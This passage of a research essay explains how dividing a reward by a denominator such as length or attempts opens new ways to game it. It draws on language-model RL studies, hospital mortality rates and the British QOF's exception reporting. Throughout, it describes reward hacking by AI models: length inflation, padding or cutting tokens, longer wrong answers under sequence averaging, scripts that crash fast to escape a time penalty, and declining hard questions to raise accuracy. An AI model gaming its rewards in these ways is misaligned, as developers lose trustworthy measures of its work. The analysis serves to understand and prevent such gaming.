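# How normalizing a reward by a denominator creates new ways to game it

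## Why rewards are divided, and what the division is meant to prevent

A hospital that treats forty thousand people a year will record more deaths than one that treats four thousand, even if its care is better. Ranking hospitals by total deaths would therefore penalize large ones for their size, so health authorities divide deaths by patients. *Evolving Healthcare Quality in Top Tertiary General Hospitals in China* defines inpatient mortality in a standard way, as deaths in hospital over some period divided by discharges in the same period. Totals can also favor size. When a developer trains a language model on a total score, with points for each good thing in an answer, the model gains by writing more. Dividing the score by the answer's length is the obvious way to remove that gain.

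Scores like these are normalized rewards. They have the form N/D, where N is whatever earns the reward (or, with deaths, the blame) and D is a length, a count, an expected result or an exposure (the amount of opportunity for the outcome to happen). The choice of D changes what the score measures. *In‐hospital mortality as the side effect of missed care* reports the same 971 deaths as 2.2% in-hospital mortality and as 4.46 deaths per 1,000 patient-days. The percentage measures the risk of dying per stay, and the rate measures the risk per day in hospital. A hospital that kept every patient a few days longer, without changing who lived, would lower its deaths per patient-day but not its percentage.

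Dividing by D keeps the hospital or the model from scoring well merely because its total is large. But if it can also change D, it has a second way to raise its score.

### How a language model gets its reward

A language model writes in tokens, each about a word or part of one, and developers measure the length of an answer in tokens. For any prompt, the model gives each possible response a probability, and a model viewed this way is called a policy.

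A reward is a number attached to a response, higher for better. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, each response is scored, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and supply the reward, but no program can do that for a request for advice. Developers instead collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, train a separate reward model to predict the choice, and use its output as the reward. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022: teach the model to answer questions, fit a reward model, then run reinforcement learning against it.

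Preference optimization shortens this recipe by skipping the separate reward model. The developer trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

Gaming, which machine-learning researchers usually call reward hacking, means raising the measured score without the improvement the score was meant to track. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training makes any high-scoring behavior more likely, regardless of why it scored well.

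### What happens without a divisor

A policy trained against a reward model usually learns to write more, even though reward models do not literally award points per sentence. In the classic demonstration, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on small Llama models with three sets of preference data. Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions; from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange; and from 59 to 94 in conversation.

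To measure how much of the improvement in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% in conversation and 53% on the technical questions, where the original answers were already close to the length limit. The researchers then replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when training used the learned reward.

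Training for length evidently changed what the answers contained as well as how long they were. The judges were language models and may have preferred long answers, but that preference can't fully explain the results. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a second term in the training objective, which penalizes drifting far from the starting model, ruled out mere repetition and pushed the policy toward fuller description.

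Those were 2023 reward models, and developers have since worked hard to remove the bias, with mixed results. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between length and score in a reward model trained the standard way, even though the training data had no explicit preference for length. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs in which people had preferred the answer that was not longer or more heavily formatted. The models agreed with the people between 20% and 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

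Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote a short and a long version of a correct answer to each of a set of grade-school mathematics questions, averaging 171 and 477 words. They checked how often five reward models scored each version above a wrong answer. All five showed some length-related bias. An older model favoured the long version, while several recent ones penalized it, even scoring short wrong answers above long correct ones.

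One might expect policies trained on such reward models to stop growing. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used one of the same five, then at the top of a public leaderboard, to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models on chat prompts:

| Model and test | Before training | Undivided reward | Reward divided by a length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
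| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

Training on the undivided reward doubled the length of the 8B model's answers on Arena-Hard. Its score also rose, but the run with a divisor scored slightly higher with answers of almost the original length, which suggests the extra length was unnecessary. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers nearly tripled in length and its score fell.

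A reward model's behaviour on a fixed set of test answers is a poor guide to what a policy will do after thousands of rounds of training against it. The tests also differed in subject, arithmetic against chat, which may explain part of the gap. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's report on a reasoning model, describes the same problem in production. The model-based judges used for rewards favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and corrections made before training often failed to hold during it. The company therefore monitored length throughout the run and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy began lengthening its outputs to gain reward.

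Longer answers are not always a sign of gaming, though. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models trained on legal and financial questions went from roughly 1,900 and 2,400 tokens per answer to about 4,900. By the end, the 5,000-token cap cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. This happened with every model used to grade the answers. The researchers say they cannot tell useful elaboration from padding.

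### Subtracting instead

Instead of dividing the reward, a developer can subtract a penalty for every token, and many do. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on a small Llama model and got the shorter answers they wanted. The model also became overconfident in its wording and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though its multiple-choice accuracy held. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty is the likely cause.

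Li and colleagues object to subtraction for a more basic reason. A subtracted length penalty rewards brevity whether or not the answer is any good, so a policy can raise its score by writing almost nothing. In their runs, performance fell at every penalty strength they tried. If the reward is divided by length instead, a worthless answer with a reward of zero still scores zero, however short it is. This advantage helps explain why people keep using ratios.

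### Four places a denominator can sit

"Normalizing by length" can refer to four different operations, and they do not all give the model the same opening.

The simplest version, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its corrections for length bias, divides the reward itself by the length of the response. Li and colleagues use a milder version that replaces the reward R with R / (1 + α·ℓ/m), where ℓ is the length of the response, m is the average length of the responses sampled for the same question, and α sets the strength. In both cases, the model sets the divisor because it writes the response, and it sets it again in every round of training.

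Preference optimization derives a score for each response from the model's own probabilities. The log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token, and no term is above zero, so longer responses tend to get lower totals. Some methods divide the total by the number of tokens to make long and short responses comparable. The model usually can't affect this divisor during training, because the pairs of responses already exist and their lengths are fixed. Training can still change how long the model's later responses tend to be. If the developer draws new pairs from the model between rounds, that change affects the divisors in the next round.

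Averaging the training loss can divide a reward's effect by the length of the response. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and in reinforcement learning each token contributes to it. Sequence averaging takes the mean over the tokens in each response, then the mean over responses. The reward itself doesn't change, but each token in a longer response gets a smaller share of its effect, and the model controls the length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code-generation research, cites a finding that the bias in GRPO, a common algorithm that averages this way, "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)".

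Factual precision, an evaluation metric, divides the number of claims in a response that evidence supports by the total number of claims. Other metrics adjust for length without dividing. Lambert notes that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic tests of chat quality, both added a linear length correction after developers had learned to score well with chatty models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that the correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with a leaderboard based on users' votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

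A metric that developers compute only after training does not influence the model during training. It affects which version they keep, because they choose the one that scored best. If they start using the metric as a reward, its divisor becomes part of the training signal, and the model's behavior determines the divisor during training as well as during evaluation.

The difference matters because training can only exploit a divisor that varies with what the model does. When the model's own responses determine the divisor in each round of training, even a small advantage from a longer or shorter response can compound. A badly chosen divisor may still teach the model something undesirable when it trains on pairs written in advance, but the model cannot change that divisor to improve its score.

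### Denominator control and fixed denominators

Denominator control is the scored party's ability to change the denominator, D, through its own behaviour or reporting. A fixed denominator is one the scored party cannot change, because it is set in advance or someone else measures it.

In model training, a formula whose denominator the model controls can differ by a single symbol from one whose denominator is fixed. Sequence averaging divides a response's loss by the response's length, which the model controls. A variant that Lambert describes divides by the maximum length the developer allows, which is constant for the whole run. The drawback of the constant is that longer responses then carry more total weight in each update.

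Health care had both kinds by the 1860s. *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* (Iezzoni, 1996) recounts a dispute over deaths in English hospitals. Many provincial hospitals refused patients who had tuberculosis or fevers or were already dying, while the big urban hospitals took everyone. Turning these patients away kept them out of a provincial hospital's denominator and made its death rate look better. It is unclear whether any hospital did this for the sake of its statistics, but they had a motive, because they depended largely on charity and their statistics showed wealthy benefactors what the money had achieved. An official report of 1863 also observed that the public still took death rates as the best sign of how healthy a hospital was.

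The statistician William Farr used a divisor that was hard to game because hospitals could not adjust it after the fact, but the result still misled most people who read it. He divided each hospital's deaths for the whole of 1861 by the number of patients in its beds on one day, 8 April. For 24 London hospitals this gave a mortality of 90.84%, which Florence Nightingale published as evidence that such places were dangerous. Dividing by everyone treated during the year gave 9.7% for the general wards of 14 London hospitals. One surgeon pointed out that by Farr's method one hospital had lost 130% of its patients. Farr replied, fairly, that the usual calculation ignored time. The average stay was 39 days at St Thomas's in London and 27 at two Dublin hospitals, so the London patients had more time to die on the ward.

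## What a ratio rewards at the margin

Whether a hospital or a model gains by changing its own denominator depends on how the piece it adds or removes compares with its current score.

Take a score N/D with D greater than zero. Add a piece worth n that counts d towards the divisor: one more claim in an answer, say, or one more patient on a ward. The score changes by

(N + n)/(D + d) − N/D = (n − d·N/D) / (D + d)

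The denominator of the fraction on the right is positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. Adding a piece raises the score exactly when its reward per unit, n/d, is greater than the average for the existing pieces, N/D. Removing a piece raises the score exactly when its n/d is below N/D.

The table below applies the rule to an answer with ten claims, eight of them correct. The last column uses a fixed denominator of 20.

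| Change | Right claims / all claims | Right claims / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Add one trivial truth | 9/11 = 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Drop one error | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Keep a single safe claim | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.05 |

When the divisor is fixed, leaving out an error no longer raises the score, and making only one claim lowers it drastically. Padding with trivial truths still raises the score, and by more than before, because the score is now just a rescaled total of true claims.

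Few people would object to rewarding a model for dropping a known error, since that improves the answer. Rewarding it for dropping claims that might be right is more of a problem. A claim with an 85% chance of being right adds an average of 0.85 to the count of right claims and 1 to the total, so it raises the expected score of an answer at 0.80 and lowers that of an answer at 0.90. The better the answer already is, the more certain a new claim has to be to raise its score. If the model may leave out whatever it likes, it does best by making only its safest claim, because N/D is an average of the pieces' own ratios, weighted by d, and an average can't exceed its highest member.

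Ecologists use the same rule to model what predators eat. *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)* describes the standard version, in which an animal should take a prey item only if its energy per unit of handling time at least equals the animal's long-term average intake. Predators eat more than just the best item because the time they spend searching also counts in the denominator, whatever they eat. The model works less well for animals that can catch and handle food faster than they can digest it, because digestion, not foraging time, then limits their intake.

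### When the numerator is negative

An empty unit (n = 0) lowers the score when N is positive but raises it when N is negative, because zero is above a negative average. For example, a loss of 6 over three units is a score of −2 per unit. Adding three empty units raises the score to −1 per unit, although the total loss is still 6.

Every rate of harm works this way. If each death counts as −1, a mortality rate is a negative score that improves with each additional patient who survives. A hospital with 44 deaths among 2,000 patients has a mortality rate of 2.2%, and it can lower that rate by admitting people whose risk of death is below 2.2%. If it admits 200 patients with minor conditions and one of them dies, its mortality rate falls to 45 in 2,200, or 2.05%, even though the original patients are no better off.

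In reinforcement learning the negative number is usually an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response scored than the others sampled for the same question. Sequence averaging divides an advantage of −1 by the number of tokens in the response, so each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this trains a policy toward longer wrong responses and shorter right ones.

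*R²PO* (2026) found a small effect in this direction. With GRPO, which uses sequence averaging, wrong answers averaged 295 tokens, compared with 281 in a reference model, while right answers stayed at 212. The test had only 100 questions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also predicts a small effect in GRPO, arguing that positive and negative responses roughly balance within each update.

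### The best length for a divided reward

For a response of length L worth N(L), the score is S(L) = N(L)/L, and its slope is

S′(L) = (1/L) · (N′(L) − N(L)/L)

N′(L) is the amount the next token would add to the numerator, N(L). Writing more raises the ratio N(L)/L as long as N′(L) is greater than the average per token so far, which is the ratio itself. If the ratio peaks somewhere between the shortest and longest possible answers, then N′(L) = N(L)/L at that peak.

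Suppose value starts accumulating at the first token and each token adds less than the one before. Each new token is then worth less than the average of those already written, so adding it lowers the value per token, and the shortest response scores highest. For example, if value grows as the square root of length, a 100-token response is worth 10 points and a 400-token response is worth 20. The longer response is worth twice as much but scores only 0.05 points per token, compared with 0.10 for the shorter one.

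*ShorterBetter* (2025) offers indirect evidence of what such an incentive does in training. It rewards a model for staying close to the length of its shortest correct response, instead of using a ratio. When the researchers dropped the correctness reward and used the shortest response of any kind as the target, training collapsed within 100 steps. It also collapsed when they kept the correctness reward but let the shortest response set the target on questions where every sample was wrong. In both cases, a wrong answer could set the target by being short.

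The result changes when an answer's opening tokens add no value. Suppose the first 100 tokens add none, perhaps because the answer has to set up the problem, and value then grows as the square root of the number of tokens that follow. A 150-token answer scores 0.047 per token, a 200-token answer 0.050 and a 400-token answer 0.043. The best length is 200 tokens, twice the length of the setup, and an answer of 100 tokens or fewer scores zero.

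The ecologist Eric Charnov published this condition in 1976 as the marginal value theorem. It describes an animal that feeds in patches, gains food more slowly the longer it stays in one, and takes time to travel between them. Dunning (1988), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, quotes Charnov's rule that the animal should leave a patch when its intake rate falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat". If T is the travel time and F(t) is the food gained in t units of time on the patch, the best stay t* satisfies F′(t*) = F(t*)/(T + t*). Replacing T with the number of tokens that earn nothing and T + t with L gives the condition for the best length.

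Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, worked out how the best stay moves when the habitat changes, and three of their results carry over to rewards:

- Longer travel always lengthens the stay, provided it doesn't alter how fast food comes in once the animal arrives. A larger starting cost therefore makes for longer answers.
- When all patches are alike, multiplying the food in every patch by the same factor leaves the stay unchanged. Doubling every reward would not change the best length either, since both sides of the condition double.
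- When patches differ, the animal may do best to leave some kinds as soon as it enters them, and enriching one kind shortens its stays on all the others.

The last result matters for a model scored on its total reward divided by its total tokens over many questions. Its best policy may be to write almost nothing on the questions where extra tokens add the least reward, which will often be the hard ones.

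Reasoning models show diminishing returns from longer reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) controlled the length of a model's reasoning by appending the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early and cutting it off at a set budget. Early on, one model gained 3.2% in accuracy for every 500 tokens. Beyond 12,000 tokens, further reasoning did harm. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on the hardest.

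Dividing accuracy by length would reward a model for stopping its reasoning before accuracy peaks. At the length that maximizes the ratio, the accuracy gained per additional token (N′) equals the average accuracy per token. That average is positive, so accuracy is still rising. For example, a model that solves 60% of problems using 5,000 tokens on each averages 6 percentage points per 500 tokens. Another 500 tokens per problem that raised accuracy by 3.2 points would lower its reward, because the gain is below that average.

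The gap between average and marginal accuracy per token can be very large. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) compares training methods by accuracy per token, among other measures. A small reasoning model started at 83.2% accuracy with 4,882 tokens per answer, or 17.0 points per thousand tokens. After training with a method called AdaptThink, it had 80.4% accuracy with 2,563 tokens, or 31.4 points per thousand. The 2,319 tokens it saved had added only about 1.2 points per thousand, so cutting them raised the ratio even though accuracy fell. At 2,563 tokens, the ratio would have improved as long as accuracy stayed above 43.7%. Another method in the same comparison raised accuracy to 84.8% with 2,915 tokens but scored lower than AdaptThink, at 29.1 points per thousand.

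Losing 2.8 points of accuracy to halve the cost may well be a good trade. But a loss of 39 points would also have been acceptable under a ratio, although few users would agree to it.

Some developers soften the effect of dividing by length. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses the term 1 + α/length^γ, where the developer chooses α and γ. With α = 100 and γ = 1, going from 100 to 200 tokens lowers the term from 2.0 to 1.5, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 lowers it only from 1.10 to 1.09. Most of the pressure to shorten therefore falls on answers that are already short, which suits the paper's aim of brevity on simple questions and accuracy on complex ones.

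### Dinkelbach's method: the ratio as a price

In the formula for adding a piece, the numerator was n − d·N/D, which is the piece's worth, n, minus the number of units it occupies, d, times the current score, N/D. Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 paper *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* used a theorem of Jagannathan's to turn this expression into a method for finding the best possible ratio.

The method replaces N/D with N − λD, where λ is a price per unit of D:

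1. Start with some price λ.
2. Find the option with the largest N − λD.
3. If that largest value is zero, stop, because λ is the best ratio. Otherwise set λ to the N/D of the option just found and go back to step 2.

The stopping test works because when the largest value of N − λD is zero, N is at most λD for every option, so no ratio exceeds λ and at least one equals it.

Suppose an answer must open with 100 tokens that earn nothing, and may then include any of four 100-token passages worth 6, 4, 2 and 1 points. Using all four gives 13 points over 500 tokens, or 2.6 per hundred. Only the first two passages exceed that rate, and keeping just those gives 10 points over 300 tokens, or about 3.33 per hundred. The same two passages exceed the new rate, so N − λD is zero with λ set to that rate, and the search ends. Maximizing the ratio excludes the other two passages even though they would improve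 the answer. Without the compulsory opening, it would exclude the second passage too, since the first alone earns 6 per hundred.

*An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems* (Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno, 1992) proves that for this kind of choice, where each piece is either in or out, the number of rounds grows at most with the logarithm of the problem's size, counting both the number of pieces and the largest number attached to any of them. So even with many pieces, finding the best ratio takes few rounds, as long as each round's choice is easy to make.

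An ordinary length penalty lets the developer set how much reward an extra token must add to be worth including, and hold that amount constant. When the reward is divided by length instead, that amount equals the current score, so it rises as the policy improves. A policy that is already doing well therefore has more reason to cut tokens.

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used Dinkelbach's form to train a small language model that writes machine-learning scripts. Scripts vary in running time, and they wanted the most reward per unit of time, so they scored each script as r − ρδ, where r is its performance, δ its running time and ρ an estimate of the best achievable rate.

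Tian and Yang noticed a loophole in subtracting a time penalty from each script's reward. When the penalty rate is correct, the best honest script scores exactly zero and every worse one scores below zero. A script that crashes on its first line earns no reward but uses almost no time, so it also scores almost zero and beats nearly every honest attempt. Tian and Yang therefore treated every failed script as if it had used the full time limit and subtracted a further 10, so the model gained nothing by failing fast. With this change, their agents outscored ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% for the same time budget, over 22 tasks with the best and worst results left out. In one task, the agent trained the ordinary way wrote a script that built 1,200 decision trees and took 13 seconds, while theirs wrote a simple regression that took 5 seconds and predicted better.

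### Averaging ratios or pooling them

Developers score many responses at once and have to combine the results. If one response makes a single claim, which is right, and another makes 100 claims, of which 50 are right, averaging the two ratios gives (1.00 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75, while dividing the total number of right claims by the total number of claims gives 51/101 ≈ 0.505.

The mean of ratios gives more weight to each claim in a short response. In this example, the lone claim counts as much as the other hundred together, so a policy can raise its average by giving one-claim answers wherever it is unsure. In the ratio of sums, a one-claim answer hardly counts and long responses carry most of the weight, so the policy gains by writing at length where claims are easy and briefly where they are hard. Averaging the training loss by sequence differs from averaging it by token in the same way.

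Statisticians worked through this choice for death rates. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts that Udny Yule distinguished a "ratio of averages" from an "average of ratios" in 1934 and pointed out that they differ only in their weights. Weighting each response's ratio by its number of claims turns the average of ratios into the pooled score. *An empirical study to check the accuracy of approximating averages of ratios* (2013) cites a related proof by Egghe that the two agree when the ratios are uncorrelated with their denominators. The pooled score minus the mean of ratios equals the covariance between ratio and denominator, divided by the average denominator, which is −0.245 in the example. A gap that opens during training is therefore a sign that score and length have become linked.

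The choice between pooling and averaging ratios can also change which journal ranks first. A journal's impact factor is the number of citations in a year to its articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles. *Simple arithmetic versus intuitive understanding* (2011) compares this pooled ratio with the average of two yearly ratios. In its example, one journal has 10 citations to 30 articles from the first year and 80 to 20 from the second, while its rival has 120 to 30 and 10 to 20. The rival leads on both measures. If each journal adds ten uncited articles in the first year, the rival still leads on the pooled measure, 2.17 to 1.50, but falls behind on the average of ratios, 1.75 to 2.13. The added articles lower the rival's average more because they dilute its better year.

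### Six levers

A ratio N/D can't always be gamed through its denominator. If D is fixed, the score can change only through N. If N is zero, changing D alone leaves the score at zero. And if every available piece has the same n/d, adding or dropping pieces has no effect, because an average of equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. Yule made this point about mortality ratios that are equal in every age group, where "no variation of weighting can make any difference". But even when the pieces are equal, the score can still be gamed by changing the unit that D counts. A hospital whose patients all run the same risk can't lower its deaths per stay by choosing among them, but it can halve that rate by recording each stay as two.

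In other cases the scored party may have up to six ways to change its score. Any change in the score can be split into a part from the numerator, N, and a part from the denominator, D, so the use of each method should show up in that breakdown. This evidence doesn't prove gaming by itself, because a hospital can also add low-risk patients simply by opening a maternity ward.

| Lever | Why the score improves | Trace it should leave |
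|---|---|---|
| Leave out hard cases | The missing pieces had an n/d below the score | D shrinks, mostly by losing hard cases; results on the remaining cases do not improve |
| Add easy ones | The new pieces have an n/d above the score | D grows and average difficulty falls; results on the original cases stay the same |
| Redraw the unit | Successes split into more units, failures merge into fewer, or the same harm falls on more units | The number of units per case changes while the amount of text or care does not |
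| Spread a penalty | N is negative, and empty units dilute it | Failures get longer and successes do not |
| Raise the expected result | N counts harm and D is the harm expected, so a larger D makes the same harm look better | Recorded difficulty rises; actual outcomes and outside measures of severity do not |
| Choose the time or population counted | Harm falls outside the count, or low-risk exposure comes into it | Events bunch just outside the boundary, and the result changes when the boundary moves |

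## Leaving hard cases out of the count

In April 2004 Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tied about a quarter of family doctors' income to measures of the quality of their care. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, covered all 10,000 or so general practices, the small partnerships in which most family doctors work. By its second year it was paying them about £1 billion. Much of that money depended on ratios whose denominators the doctors reported themselves.

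Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2007), in *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract*, set out how the payment worked. For each of 65 clinical indicators, such as the share of heart patients with controlled blood pressure, a practice's score was

N / (P − E)

N is the number of patients who received the care or reached the target. P is the number the practice reported as having the disease, and E is the number it "exception reported", or declared unsuitable for that indicator. Doctors could except a patient on nine grounds, including terminal illness, a bad reaction to the drug, refusal of treatment and failure to respond to three invitations in a year.

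A score of 25% or less earned nothing. Above that, pay rose linearly with the score up to a threshold of 50% to 90%, depending on the indicator, and then stayed flat.

Suppose a practice has 100 heart patients, 60 of whom have their blood pressure under control, and points rise from zero at 25% to the maximum at 70%. If the practice excepts nobody, meaning it leaves no patients out of the count, it scores 60% and earns (60 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 78%, of the available points. It can earn the rest by bringing ten more patients under control, or by excepting 15 of the 40 whose blood pressure is still high, the fewest that would lift its score past 70% (60/85 is 70.6%). At 2005/6 prices, a practice of average size would gain about £526 a year from one indicator by excepting patients in this way.

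The practice could instead shrink P by never recording the 15 as heart patients. That would give the same 60/85 but pay less, because the price of a point rose with the square root of the share of the practice's patients recorded as having the disease. With 15 fewer patients on the register, the price would fall by about 8% for every heart indicator, including this one. A practice scoring above the threshold had the opposite incentive, because adding patients to the register raised the price and lost it no points as long as its score stayed above the threshold.

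### What Scottish practices did

Gravelle and colleagues looked for both kinds of misreporting in the records of 916 Scottish practices over the scheme's first two years. The price of a point rose from £70 in the first year to £124.60 in the second, an increase of 78% (the paper says 75%). A practice below the threshold therefore had much more to gain from an exception in the second year, while a practice above it still had nothing to gain.

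Comparing practices within a single year would have been misleading, because excepting many patients makes a practice more likely to end up above the threshold. In the second year, practices above the threshold did have higher exception rates, by 0.79 percentage points. The researchers therefore grouped practices by their position relative to the threshold in the first year and compared their exception rates in the second, across 41 indicators, adjusting for patients' health, age, education and ethnicity.

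The practices that had missed a threshold now had an exception rate 0.87 percentage points higher than the others. The average exception rate was 7.92%. Gravelle and colleagues conclude that these practices may have wrongly excepted 0.87% of their patients, or 10.9% of all those excepted.

It is uncertain whether practices excepted these patients wrongly, because honest searching would produce the 0.87 points just as cheating would. A practice short of its target has a reason to search its records for patients it may legitimately except, which a practice already past the target lacks.

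A second comparison is harder to explain innocently. Practices that had managed their own budgets in the 1990s, under an arrangement called fundholding, reported scores 0.6 points higher than other practices. They did not treat a detectably larger share of all their patients with the disease, but they excepted more of them. It is hard to see why a patient's suitability for treatment should depend on how the practice once handled its money, unless former fundholders served different patients in some way the data missed.

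The disease registers also changed in the direction that earned practices more money. Practices that had been above the threshold on all of a disease's indicators later reported about 4 more cases per 100 expected than practices that had been above it on none. The difference was in the same direction for all eight diseases tested and was statistically significant for four: diabetes, asthma, high blood pressure and stroke. This is weaker evidence of gaming than the exceptions, because a well-run practice would both identify more of its patients who have a disease and treat more of them.

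Most practices did not need either method. Weighted by the points at stake, practices were above the upper threshold 90.8% of the time in 2005/6, and they could have treated 12.4% fewer patients without losing any pay. Gravelle and colleagues took this as a sign that the doctors cared about their patients as well as their income.

### The case for exceptions

Guidelines do not suit every patient. Roland (2016), in *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?*, gives the example of a patient with diabetes who is dying of lung cancer. No sensible doctor would try rigorously to control that patient's cholesterol. Exception reporting lets British practices leave such patients out of the count. Roland helped to develop it as an adviser to the pay negotiations, so he is not neutral, but he describes a worse alternative. Some American doctors under performance pay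 reportedly removed uncooperative patients from their lists altogether, whereas a British patient left out of the count still has a doctor.

Exceptions were also fairly rare. Roland reports that the median practice initially excluded 5.3% of patients, although 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. Tim Doran and colleagues concluded in 2008 that gaming was rare, according to *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* in Contemporary Pediatrics.

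A later study by some of the same researchers, *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (2012), covered 8,229 English practices and 37 indicators, and found a median exception rate of 2.7%. About 41% of exceptions were logistical, mostly for patients who had just joined the practice or received their diagnosis. Another 30% were for patients who refused the care, and 19% were for medical reasons. Exceptions added a total of £30.8 million to the cost of the scheme, or 58p per patient.

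Practices that had missed full pay the year before recorded more patient refusals, as Gravelle and colleagues found in Scotland. Refusals are also difficult to audit because they depend partly on how hard the doctor tried to persuade the patient.

Doran's and Gravelle's conclusions differ less than they seem to. If about a tenth of exceptions in the practices with a motive were improper, the improper ones would still account for less than 1% of those practices' patients. Roland concludes that some gaming occurred, but not on a large scale.

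The patients left out were the harder cases. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2015), in *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes*, followed 2.46 million patients of 644 practices. Compared with patients who had one condition, those with four or more had nearly 69 times the odds of being excepted on medical grounds. Patients excepted on those grounds had a 37% higher risk of dying in the following year than patients who stayed in the count, after adjustment for age and illness, and those who had refused care had a 20% higher risk. Roland notes that doctors may have rightly spared dying patients pointless treatment, or that the patients may have died sooner because they went without care. Honest doctors and doctors gaming the measure would both leave out the sickest patients, so we can't distinguish them by how sick the excluded patients were.

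Kontopantelis and colleagues also describe a rule that favored the practices. If an excepted patient met the target anyway, the national system cancelled the exception. On average, 48% of excepted diabetes patients met the target.

Suppose a practice marks 30 of its 100 patients as exceptions. Fourteen of those 30 meet the target, as do 50 of the other 70. Leaving out all 30 would give a score of 50/70, or 71%. The scheme left out only the 16 who missed the target, which gives 64/84, or 76%. A practice could therefore choose its exceptions at random and still raise its score, because the denominator excluded only patients who missed the target.

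### Raising the target

Doctors could earn full pay well before they had treated everyone, because the pay thresholds were below 100% and practices could leave some patients out of the count as exceptions. *"Mind the gap!" Evaluation of the performance gap attributable to exception reporting* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2008) compared the share of the maximum pay that 8,407 English practices earned with the share of patients they treated. The average gap was 13.3 percentage points. Thresholds accounted for 52% of it and exceptions for the rest. For beta blockers, which reduce deaths among patients with heart disease, the gap was 48 points, 25 of them due to exceptions.

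Fleetcroft and colleagues proposed raising every upper threshold to 100% while keeping exceptions for unsuitable patients. In theory this would remove the slack, but it would also increase the reward for excepting patients. The practice with 60 treated patients out of 100 needs 15 exceptions to reach a threshold of 70% and 34 to reach 90%. At 100%, it would gain from excepting all 40 untreated patients.

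Some practices seem to respond this way. Roland cites a local scheme that offered practices extra pay for meeting higher targets in cardiovascular care. They met the targets largely by excepting more patients. When the national target for flu vaccination went up, exceptions rose by 0.26% overall and by 0.5% in practices that had started the year further from the target.

The scheme is voluntary and still runs in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*, a guide from the BMA, the doctors' union. Scotland left in April 2016, as *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* records. NHS England has since raised targets again. For 2025/26 it withdrew 212 points from older indicators and moved 141 of them to nine indicators for preventing heart disease and stroke, with higher upper thresholds. Exceptions remain, now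 called "personalised care adjustments", and have their own section in NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026). If practices behave as they did before, exceptions on those nine indicators will have risen.

*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* compared practices that left the scheme with those that stayed. The practices that left did worse on several indicators, but they also tended to except fewer patients. Counting the excepted patients too narrowed the difference in performance, so part of it came from leaving patients out of the denominator. The data could not show whether the exceptions were justified.

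### Models that decline to answer

A language model can leave a hard case out of its score by declining to answer. In SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy on attempted questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts, so the model controls the divisor by choosing which questions to answer.

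Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five published methods for making models more factual. One of them, KnowRL, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model not to assert what it doesn't know. Its creators had reported that it raised a model's SimpleQA score from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues ran the released model on 500 of the questions and found a similar rise:

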